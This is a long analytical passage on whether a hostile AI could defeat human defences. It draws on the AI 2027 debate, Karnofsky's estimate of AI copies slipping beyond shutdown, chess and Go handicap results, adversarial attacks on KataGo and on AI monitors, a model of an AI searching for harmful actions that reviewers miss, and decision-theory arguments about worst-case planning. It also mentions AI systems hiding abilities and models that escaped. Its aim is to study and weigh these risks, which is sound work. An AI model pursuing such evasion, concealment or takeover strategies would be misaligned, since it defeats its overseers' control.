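A different objection is that a superintelligent AI would face stronger defences than people have today. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He is responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030, then triggers the germs with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though medicine in the scenario has cured cancer by 2029.

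He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and simple improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, near the top of his rough range of 10 to 20. He expects this to stop even measles. Without immunity or precautions, one person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 brings that down to one or fewer, so an outbreak would not grow, but dividing by 10 would leave it growing slowly. The calculation also assumes that the three measures work independently. In addition, someone designing a germ could aim for one more infectious than measles.

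Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in software, because developers with good enough AI will find a program's bugs before they release it. The scenario has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, or 240 billion years of human-speed thought every year. He argues that if these copies could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much less powerful than it is in the scenario. Claude's proofs about 123 libraries are an early sign that AI can do this kind of work for defenders.

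Persuasion is the hardest case, and Buterin would give people a personal AI that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the persuader. Even partial defences could deter an AI that already holds a strong position and has something to lose from a failed attack. He names three conditions for these defences to work: physical security must be run by local authorities who are not puppets of Consensus-1, Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everybody's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

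Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, including germs. But in that ending of *AI 2027* no such rival exists, because nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone. Another participant in Kokotajlo's discussion pointed out that the defensive technology would also come from AI, and that if all the best systems were allied, they could withhold it or supply poor versions. Yudkowsky asked why, if defences keep pace with threats, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions they had developed while using chatbots.

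The researcher Tom Davidson suggested a check on AI systems that hold back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI of holding back and could train against the behaviour. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would ever agree on whether an omission was sinister. He also feared that friendly AI systems six months behind the leader would lose, while Davidson thought six months mattered little if a takeover required physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

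By this stage both sides are arguing about a bounded adversary. Kokotajlo's prediction depends on how far ahead the leading AI is, whether any capable system is on the human side, and who makes the defensive equipment. He makes a serious case that all three could go badly. His argument requires one AI to beat only the defences that people would have in that situation, some of which the adversary would have built, rather than every possible defence.

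### Several hundred million human-level AIs

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached an equally grave conclusion in 2022 without assuming superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that each AI can do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer and, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity.

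The danger comes from the number of AI copies. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that a developer who had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each. Even if the initial number of copies were 100 times smaller than calculated, they would outnumber the US armed forces before any of this growth.

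Karnofsky expects the AI systems to behave well until they can operate somewhere safe from people trying to switch off their computers. They might recruit human allies to buy property and rent servers for them, or take over a company's computers while faking the work the company expects to see. He also doubts that many companies with many AI systems would keep one another in check, because the AI systems could side with each other against all the companies.

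Because Karnofsky limits the skill of each AI and estimates how many there would be, critics can check the steps of his argument. They can dispute the cost of running a copy, or ask whether copies that work for rival companies could coordinate without anybody noticing. The weakest step is from the AIs' numbers to their safety from shutdown, where Karnofsky writes that a large population of AIs would probably "find some way". He appeals to unspecified ingenuity here, much as Yudkowsky does, though he then describes several ways in detail. All of them involve property, servers or human accomplices, which banks, data centres and police forces already have some practice in tracing.

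## How far greater intelligence makes up for fewer resources

Yudkowsky and Soares could safely predict that Stockfish would beat them because both sides in a normal chess game start with the same pieces. A newly built AI with hostile aims would start with far less than its opponents, since it would have no army or land and would run on computers that other people can unplug. Chess gives a rough way to measure how much skill can make up for such a disadvantage, because strong players have long "given odds" to weaker ones, starting without some of their pieces to make the game close.

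### A weak player with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used handicap games to test a claim by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal played Stockfish 14 at the highest level on the chess site Lichess, where it had one second per move.

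Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. titotal had an estimated rating of 1100 and Stockfish 3549. With equal pieces, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)),

or about one in 1.3 million. The results with unequal pieces were very different:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | Human result |
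|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins (90%) |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins (50%) |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win (2%) |
| Knight | a few | no wins |

Four games are too few to show much, since two wins out of four are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. But a player with a one-in-a-million chance of winning each game could not plausibly win nine out of ten.

titotal won at queen odds by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn), the human began with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the score becomes 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. An extra rook is worth nearly as many points as two extra bishops but helped much less, because a rook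 usually stays in its corner until late in the game. By the time it could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

A handicap is also worth more to a strong player than to a weak one. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near the level of international master, the title below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even though he played without a queen.

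titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources is always too great for intelligence to overcome, but does not claim to know how great it would have to be in a conflict with AI. That is enough to refute Miles's general claim. It leaves open whether a queen would be enough against a different program.

### The same handicap against Leela

The chess engine Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the opponent's best reply. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against perfect play, so this method does little to favor the moves that a person would find hardest to answer.

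The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a neural-network chess program, built a series of bots that do look for such moves. They trained the network on games in which it gave knight odds to a program imitating strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). In an unofficial match, the new network then gave knight odds to the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14 games, drawing two and losing two.

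*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this approach to a choice in rock, paper, scissors. A player who throws at random cannot be exploited, but gains nothing from an opponent who always throws rock. Switching to paper beats that opponent, at the risk of losing to scissors. Leela takes a similar risk when it retreats to avoid exchanges and chooses strange pawn formations that people have little experience with. An opponent of its own strength would probably punish these moves, but people often fail to. Avoiding exchanges also hinders the plan that worked so well against Stockfish.

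By 6 December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games, about 698,000 of them without a queen. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a human now needs to be near international master level to break even at queen odds in blitz, a fast form of chess. Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* puts the break-even Lichess blitz rating in spring 2025 at 2767 when Leela played White and 2607 when it played Black, in games with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move.

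titotal's rating on the same scale was 1200. Even with Leela playing Black, the Elo formula predicts a score of about one point in 3,300 games. The formula is crude over such a large gap, and a slower game would help the human, but this is a long way from nine wins in ten.

Anyone who had concluded from the Stockfish games that an extra queen was a safe advantage for a player of this level would therefore have been wrong about Leela. Both engines played without a queen, but Leela did better because it had learned how people go wrong, not because it found objectively better moves. A test of a handicap has to specify what the opponent knows about the defender, and a cautious tester would first train the opponent on the defender's mistakes.

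Future programs may overcome larger handicaps than Leela can. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that Leela learned from an average of many players, and that a future version could study the past games of the person it is facing. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that adapts in this way in two simplified forms of poker. It uses the history of previous hands to exploit weak opponents, and still performs well against opponents who play the theoretically safe strategy.

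The online results probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap while losers keep trying, and that many people copy Leela's fast play and do worse as a result. A large enough handicap can also still let an inexperienced player win. One commenter there, who had played only about 15 ordinary games but had read some chess books, beat Leela after several attempts when it lacked both bishops and both knights. With so few pieces left on Leela's side, the commenter had few threats to check.

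### Time to think

The Jerusalem tournament in November 2025 gave people much more time. The Lc0 project reports that the human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. Most of the games were at rook odds. Leela won 18 of these, drew eight and lost five against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Humans won only when their accuracy score, as measured by Stockfish, was at least 97%.

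Leela's results at rook odds corresponded to a rating of 2321 in Jerusalem, compared with 2909 in blitz games against some of the world's top 50 players. Lc0 attributes the difference of about 600 points to the time limits. The difference in opponents may also explain part of it, because Leela performed better against stronger players even within the Jerusalem tournament. Leela often allowed early draws, which weaker players accepted and stronger ones declined.

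Even one extra second a move can help a human against a stronger chess engine. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games against a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them with three minutes a side, so the organisers added one second a move. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave a winner over a minute of extra time. After that, only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14.

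Extra time also helped Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go, in a match against the program KataGo in July 2026. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and can capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points of territory, and had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

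Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by four and a half points. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), from South Korea, reports that he won the third by eleven and a half points and credits a strategy of avoiding fights, which is much like exchanging pieces in chess when a queen ahead. However, KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a Go program trained against imitations of people, as Leela was, might have overcome the same handicap.

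How much time people overseeing AI have to think depends partly on design. A rule that an AI system's riskier requests must wait a day for approval gives its overseers something like the Jerusalem time limit, while a system that needs a human decision within seconds gives them about as little time as players have in a blitz game.

### Simple play that beats superhuman programs

KataGo has also lost to a much weaker player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, yet human amateurs could beat the program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often its estimate dropped only one move before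 it lost the whole ring.

More search helped KataGo only a little. With ten million search steps per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of games. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

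Later defences have not removed the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- KataGo's developer, David Wu, had added positions containing rings to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the strongest version from May 2024, even at 65,536 search steps a move.
- Tseng and colleagues put another version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The last attacker still won 42% of games at the same search depth, after using about a quarter of the computation that had gone into the defender.
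- They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games.

Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explains that rings of stones rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, and that they can take an enormous number of forms. Training on some of them does not teach the program to handle the rest, though people grasp the general idea easily.

Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to defend against any fixed attack. Each defence they tested lost to some attacker, but no single attacker beat every defence. The original attacker failed against the retrained KataGo, and every successful attacker had trained against the version it faced.

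That practice was possible because Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position and play against a frozen copy as often as they wanted. AI developers have at least this much access to their own models, so they could search for weaknesses in the same way, although a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The method could also work against developers who use one AI system to monitor another. The monitor may have a blind spot like KataGo's, and a less capable system that had practised against the monitor might get past it.

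An opponent's blind spot is useful only to someone who can find and reach it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a position that Stockfish evaluates as winning for White, although a beginner can see that neither side can make progress. Stockfish still beats everyone because opponents can rarely steer a game into such a position.

### What the games leave out

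Both players can see the whole board in chess and Go, but people and a hostile AI could each hide information from the other. One commenter on titotal's post argues that such an AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might not learn of the conflict until they had lost. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes researchers on AI control, who expect early AI systems to know little about the countermeasures they face and to have few chances to practise against them. Leela practised extensively against imitation humans, whereas a confined AI might have no practice against its actual guards, though it would have read a great deal about people in general.

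New technology favours the more intelligent side, as titotal accepts, and chess lacks this advantage because players cannot invent new pieces during a game. Persuasion probably favours that side too, and it is also missing from chess, where pieces never change sides. The effect of allies is less clear. An AI system could recruit people, but each recruit might report it. People could also have AI systems on their side, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent but controllable AI with far greater resources might defeat a more intelligent one. Kokotajlo and Buterin disagreed about whether such an ally would be available.

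People have an advantage, at least at first, because they can shut the AI down. A chess player may not unplug Stockfish, but while an AI depends on human-run power stations and data centres, somebody who knows where it is running can stop it at any moment. titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your servers at 800 km/h. People lose this advantage if the AI can move to computers that they cannot find or reach.

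Chess players can also try again after losing, as titotal did, learning from about 20 losses at rook odds before getting a draw. People might get no second chance after an AI takeover, and an AI caught attempting one might not either. The first serious attempt therefore matters more than an average over many games, and the chess results are weak evidence of who would win it.

The net effect of these omissions depends on the AI system's situation. As long as developers can watch the system closely and switch it off, its position may be worse than that of Stockfish playing without a queen. Once it has copies of itself elsewhere, money and human helpers, most of the omissions work in its favour.

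### Limits that more thought does not remove

Some obstacles would slow down an adversary of any intelligence. One is chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in systems such as the weather. Suppose an error grows by a factor g in each unit of time. If the initial measurement is off by δ and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

log(Δ/δ) / log g

units. In AI Impacts' pinball example, g is 5 for each bounce, so measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely allows the player to predict only about four more bounces. Better reasoning can remove mistakes in the calculation, but it cannot supply the missing digits of the measurement. For the weather, the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting measurement errors to a tenth would extend day-to-day forecasts by up to five days.

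An adversary can get around the limits that chaos puts on prediction by choosing a plan that works in any weather, or by correcting its course along the way, as a pinball player does with the flippers. To make corrections, it needs continuing access to information and some means of acting, and defenders may be able to restrict both. Chaos therefore most hinders plans that must run for a long time without feedback.

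Experiments also take time. Suppose a research project needs six months of thinking and six months of waiting for results. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would finish the thinking in about 26 minutes, but it would still have to wait six months for the results. A trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes five years, however many patients enrol.

Greater intelligence can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments by choosing more informative ones, using simulations, or finding the answer in existing data. An adversary with enough laboratories can also run many experiments at once, but this helps less when each test depends on the result of the last. How much delay it could avoid depends on the subject. A new material or medicine eventually has to work outside a computer. Claude did not need a laboratory for its attack on HAWK, because it could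 check its ideas by calculation.

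## When it is sound to assume the worst case

Chaos and slow experiments would limit even a very intelligent adversary, but a planner may still ignore these limits and prepare for the worst case. Whether this is sensible depends on the planner's reason. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) argues that AI safety researchers often confuse several different reasons for assuming the worst case.

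### Five reasons and five answers

One reason to assume the worst case is that something is working against the planner. Shlegeris expects a misaligned AI to find a harmful action that ten clever people would miss when checking its proposals.

Sometimes nothing is working against the planner, but most of the possible outcomes are bad. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training can lead to a deceptive model in more ways than it can lead to a robustly aligned one. This could be true even though nobody wants a deceptive model. Developers could still get an aligned model by chance, and their odds would be even if half the models that training might produce were aligned.

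A planner may also want a solution that works in as many situations as possible. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew that most messages have no eavesdropper, but a method that works with one present also works without one. Similarly, some AI researchers look for training methods that don't rely on examining a model's internal workings, even though they expect to have some tools for this.

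Another reason concerns where effort does the most good. Suppose that the chance of avoiding disaster, P, follows a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − w)),

where d is the difficulty of the problem and w is the amount of work people have done on it. A little extra work then raises P at a rate of P(1 − P). The rate is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same work achieves about 25 times as much when the outcome is in the balance. People who think disaster is unlikely should therefore prepare for a worse situation than they expect. By the same argument, pessimists should prepare for a better one.

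Finally, many small risks can add up. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. That is unlikely, but there may be 100 other equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Eliminating 90 of them would reduce that to just under 10%.

Someone who hears that a scenario is far-fetched should give a different answer in each case. Shlegeris's answers are roughly these:

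| Reason for assuming the worst | Answer to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is working against us | It would be a strange action, but a powerful search is looking for actions like it. Show me that there is no such search, or that it can't succeed. |
| Most possibilities are bad | I disagree. Let's argue about how common the bad ones are. |
| We want a general solution | Perhaps, but a solution would also work in easier cases. Show me that my assumption makes the problem impossible. |
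| Our effort matters most there | I agree, but this is where we can make the biggest difference. |
| Many small risks add up | I agree, but we should still try to get rid of all of them. |

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris credits, reduces the list to two questions: when should people believe that things will go badly, and when should they concentrate on the cases where they do? Confusing the two leads to bad arguments. The threat model of public-key cryptography includes an eavesdropper, but this isn't evidence that eavesdropping is common. Likewise, a researcher who assumes a model is misaligned to find a general solution has given no evidence that any model is misaligned.

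The search for a general solution can also fail because the worst-case assumption is too harsh. One commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that worst-case assumptions usually make machine learning problems impossible. For instance, an adversary who could choose the correct labels for photographs a classifier has never seen could make all the classifier's answers wrong. The commenter also expected that nobody could use the techniques of the time to make a language model fully robust to attack. Repeated failures to defend KataGo suggest that this expectation was reasonable. Researchers can still assume the worst about one part of a problem and use ordinary statistics for the rest.

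### A thousand possible actions

How often an adversary causes harm can depend heavily on its ability to search. Suppose an AI system can take any of 1,000 actions, and its reviewers would block every harmful action except three. If the system picks at random, it causes harm 0.3% of the time.

Now suppose that it is looking for one of those three. It examines actions drawn at random, and can recognise a harmful action that the reviewers would miss. With k independent draws, its chance of finding one is 1 − 0.997ᵏ. The last column gives its chances after the reviewers have learned to catch two of the three:

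| Actions examined | Three that reviewers miss | One that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 26% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

(A thousand draws can still fail because some of them repeat. A system that went through the whole list in order would be certain to succeed.)

Shlegeris rejects the argument that things will probably be fine because only a small share of possible actions would be disastrous. The table supports him, since the same three actions can mean a risk of 0.3% or 95%. He also writes that developers who remove only some of a misaligned AI's strategies "haven't made much progress at all". That is true of a system with unlimited search, but against one that can examine 100 actions, catching two of the three cuts the risk by almost two thirds.

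The number of actions a system can examine matters only relative to how rare the ones reviewers miss are. If the reviewers missed three actions in a billion, a system that examined 1,000 at random would have about three chances in a million of finding one. But an intelligent system would not search at random. Claude's attack on HAWK worked because it exploited the structure of the problem, which saved it an enormous number of random guesses. People who disagree about whether reviewers can contain an AI system often disagree, without saying so, about how much better than random its search would be.

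The example also assumes that the system knows a great deal. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 actions are harmful and the system can recognise all 50, but has no idea which three the reviewers would miss. If it tries one of the 50, it has a 6% chance of getting through and a 94% chance of alerting the reviewers. Thinking for longer would help only if the system could learn something about the reviewers by doing so.

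A search can be dangerous even if the system isn't looking for harm. In *Optimization Amplifies*, Scott Garrabrant argues that optimisation, adversarial or not, can drastically change a small probability of failure. If the three harmful actions were also the quickest ways to finish a task, a system optimising only for speed would find them as reliably as a hostile one.

### Whether training is an adversary

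Developers train AI models with gradient descent, an automatic procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors on training examples. Shlegeris argues that a misaligned model may try to get past its overseers, but that gradient descent is not directed at producing such a model. There may be a possible model that would pass every test in training and then kill everyone, but the danger depends on how common such models are among those that training might produce.

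*Extreme Security* makes a similar complaint about how people discuss alignment. Somebody proposes that two AI systems debate each other, and a critic replies that they might learn to read each other's code and make deals that harm humans. Somebody else proposes using only weaker AI systems as assistants, and a critic replies that one of them might be hiding its abilities. In the post's view, such critics imagine a supervillain who designs the AI to pass every check. Developers will face whatever their training method produces, so anyone who claims that a check will fail, and not merely that it might, needs to show that the method is likely to produce such an AI. The post concedes that this reasoning is fragile and that nobody should risk the world on it, since nobody knows which method will produce the first very advanced systems.

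One commenter there defends the critics without assuming an adversary. The argument treats training and testing as a filter that two kinds of model can pass: aligned models, and misaligned models that happen to have features that fool the tests. If one candidate in 10,000 is misaligned and fools the tests, and one in 100 is aligned, only about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If one in a million is aligned, the figure is 99%. The commenter thinks that alignment is very rare, which would make the second case closer to the truth. These numbers are only illustrations, and gradient descent does not pick candidates at random. But under this argument, better tests help in the ordinary way. In the second case, if misaligned models fooled the tests a thousandth as often, their share of the models that pass would fall from 99% to about 9%.

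*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that developers should treat training itself as an adversary. Developers have to rely on assumptions, for example that they reward only good behaviour. If an assumption is false, a system that learns better than people may discover this, or something that follows from it. The developers would then be better off if their system were a worse learner. The post considers this conflict enough to make the situation adversarial, even if nothing in it wants to hurt anyone.

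Its examples come from outside AI and involve no intent to thwart anybody. In one, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected beetle populations that had few adults. Some populations laid fewer eggs, but others took longer to mature or ate more of their young. In another, players of a home-made fantasy game discover that the rules let them mix bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion into a bomb. They use it to blow up the villain the organiser had meant them to fight in an epic battle.

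The post gives the example of an AI being trained to program. It earns reward for programs that perform well and loses reward for security flaws. When it writes a program with a flaw that its trainers cannot detect, they give it full reward, so the training reinforces writing flaws they cannot see.

This example also assumes that the hidden flaw improves the score or makes the program easier to write. Leaving out a security check may do both, because the program has less to do. Training would then favour the flaw about as persistently as an enemy would, with plenty of opportunity over millions of attempts. If the flaw has neither benefit, training has no particular tendency to produce it, because a program without the flaw would have earned full reward too. Training might still produce such a flaw by accident, and developers could then reasonably ask how often.

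A commenter on the post makes a related objection, that a system's ability to notice a false assumption is neither necessary for harm nor enough to cause it. A nuclear reactor built on false assumptions can fail without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it.

Another sceptic, commenting on *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, objects that in computer security, people get credit for a possible failure only when they can demonstrate it. According to the commenter, AI safety researchers had demonstrated very few of the failures they proposed, and only in toy systems. This objection became weaker in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped. Those models were not toy systems, though their escapes do not show that training produces models with the goal of deceiving people.

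### Maximin

Decision theorists have long debated whether to assume the worst when no adversary exists. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considers an experimenter who has to choose a rule for making decisions, δ, without knowing the true state of the world, F. The risk r(F, δ) is roughly the loss to expect from using that rule in that state. A minimax rule, δ₀, has the smallest maximum risk:

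max over F of r(F, δ₀) ≤ max over F of r(F, δ), for every δ.

Stated in terms of gains instead of losses, this becomes the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome.

Wald treats the problem as a game between the experimenter and Nature. He admits that Nature can hardly be said to want to maximise the experimenter's risk, but thinks it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, because the experimenter does not know what Nature has chosen. The case for assuming the worst is stronger against a real opponent. In a large class of games, a player using a minimax strategy has nothing to fear if the opponent discovers it. Kerckhoffs similarly wanted a cipher system to remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked.

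Wald also found that, under fairly weak conditions, using a minimax rule is equivalent to averaging over the possibilities with the least favourable probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* has an example that shows what this can involve:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

Maximin chooses A, because its worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. If Scenario 1 has probability p, A is worth 6 + p on average and B is worth 5 + 10p, so A is better only if p is less than 1/9, or about 11%. Somebody who uses maximin here is acting as if p were that low. If p is really 99%, they give up nearly eight points on average to avoid a possible loss of one.

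The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was unusable as a general rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, a dull job and death, so anyone following it would have to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

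Harsanyi's alternative is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the New York job is worth 20, the Chicago job 100 and death minus a million. Flying is the better choice if the chance of a crash is below about one in 12,500. Harsanyi concludes that maximin is reasonable only when it gives nearly as good a result as this calculation.

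### Rawls's conditions

Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he advised them to choose as if an enemy were going to assign their places. He did not recommend this for everyday decisions, and gave three conditions that make it rational:

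- The people choosing have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have outcomes they could not accept.

The encyclopedia gives an example in which the last two conditions determine whether maximin is reasonable. One option gives a person either nothing or 100 units of something, and the other gives either 0.01 or 1. A person following maximin would choose the second option, which seems absurd unless they will die without at least 0.01. Rawls later wrote that the lack of probabilities was the least important condition.

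The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted these conditions to environmental policy. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes an example in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the probabilities would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid risking the bullet. Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block any option by inventing a terrible outcome. Sunstein notes that calling an outcome unrealistic already involves some judgement of its probability.

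Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two attitudes that could motivate worst-case rules. Ambiguity-averse people decide pessimistically because they cannot give precise probabilities. Risk-avoidant people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. Better forecasts would therefore change the minds of ambiguity-averse people more readily.

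### Schneier's objections

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, from whom Yudkowsky took the term "security mindset", is also a critic of worst-case thinking. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, a response to American policy on terrorism and airline security, Schneier (2010) complains that people imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. They ignore the benefits of an action and the drawbacks of preventing it, and they wrongly expect anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible. This way of thinking also concentrates on what people don't know, so it favors imagination over knowledge.

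His most damaging objection is that worst-case thinking can support either side of an argument. A nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. A company that builds a powerful AI system might lose control of it, but if the company stops, a less careful rival might build one and lose control of that. Human extinction is the worst outcome of both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. The company has to judge how likely extinction is under each option, or find another option that removes both dangers, such as an agreement that also binds the rival.

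One reader who disagreed with Schneier pointed to the oil spill then under way in the Gulf of Mexico, which the industry had dismissed as unthinkable. Another argued that made-up probabilities are worse than admitted ignorance, citing the models banks used to price mortgage investments before the financial crisis. Schneier's objections are strongest when worst-case thinking replaces any attempt to compare the downsides of the options. They have less force against a cipher designer who assumes a powerful attacker, because using a slightly longer key takes little extra computation.

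### Testing the conditions on AI

Extinction and permanent loss of control clearly meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes. The other conditions are harder to apply.

Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no good way to answer. He defends maximin against economists who say it requires infinite risk aversion, arguing that their criticism assumes people have probabilities to work with. But he thinks complete ignorance is rare and regulators can usually give a range.

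A range of probabilities may be enough to justify precautions without using maximin. Suppose everybody agreed that the chance of extinction was between 1% and 50%. Even at 1%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be about 80 million. Someone could argue for very expensive precautions on that basis, but would still have to defend the 1%. This is an example of Harsanyi's point that maximin and expected-value reasoning often agree when maximin is reasonable.

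Whether the condition about gains is met depends on the precaution. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst-case scenarios associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. People care a great deal about those gains, so a permanent ban on AI fails the condition. A temporary pause postpones many of them, but people who die during the pause of diseases that AI could have cured by then lose them for good. Requiring a second reviewer for an AI system's riskiest actions sacrifices so little that it easily meets the condition. Sunstein recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. His example is a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which he thinks would probably be a mistake.

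Another decision rule, minimax regret, counts lost benefits directly. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release an AI system that would be worth 100 if it is safe, and holding it back is worth nothing either way. If releasing an unsafe system would mean a loss of 50, the maximum regret is 50 for releasing it and 100 for holding it back, so under this rule the company should release it. If the loss would be 1,000, the company should hold it back. Under maximin, it should hold the system back in both cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over which rule better captures the idea of precaution. Defenders of maximin argue that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome.

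By itself, Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic rules out very little in AI. A model that copies itself to an outside server is a realistic threat, but one that escapes by discovering new physics is harder to assess. Shlegeris gives such scenarios less weight than Yudkowsky does. Shlegeris expects a misaligned model would wait for its developers to connect it to the internet, since that is how they make money.

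### When to use probabilities

The best reason for assuming the worst case is that an adversary will respond to the defence. Suppose an AI system writes code and sends emails, and its overseers have time to inspect only one of the two each day. Each failure in the one they don't inspect costs $10,000. They know from experience that nine out of ten honest mistakes are in the code.

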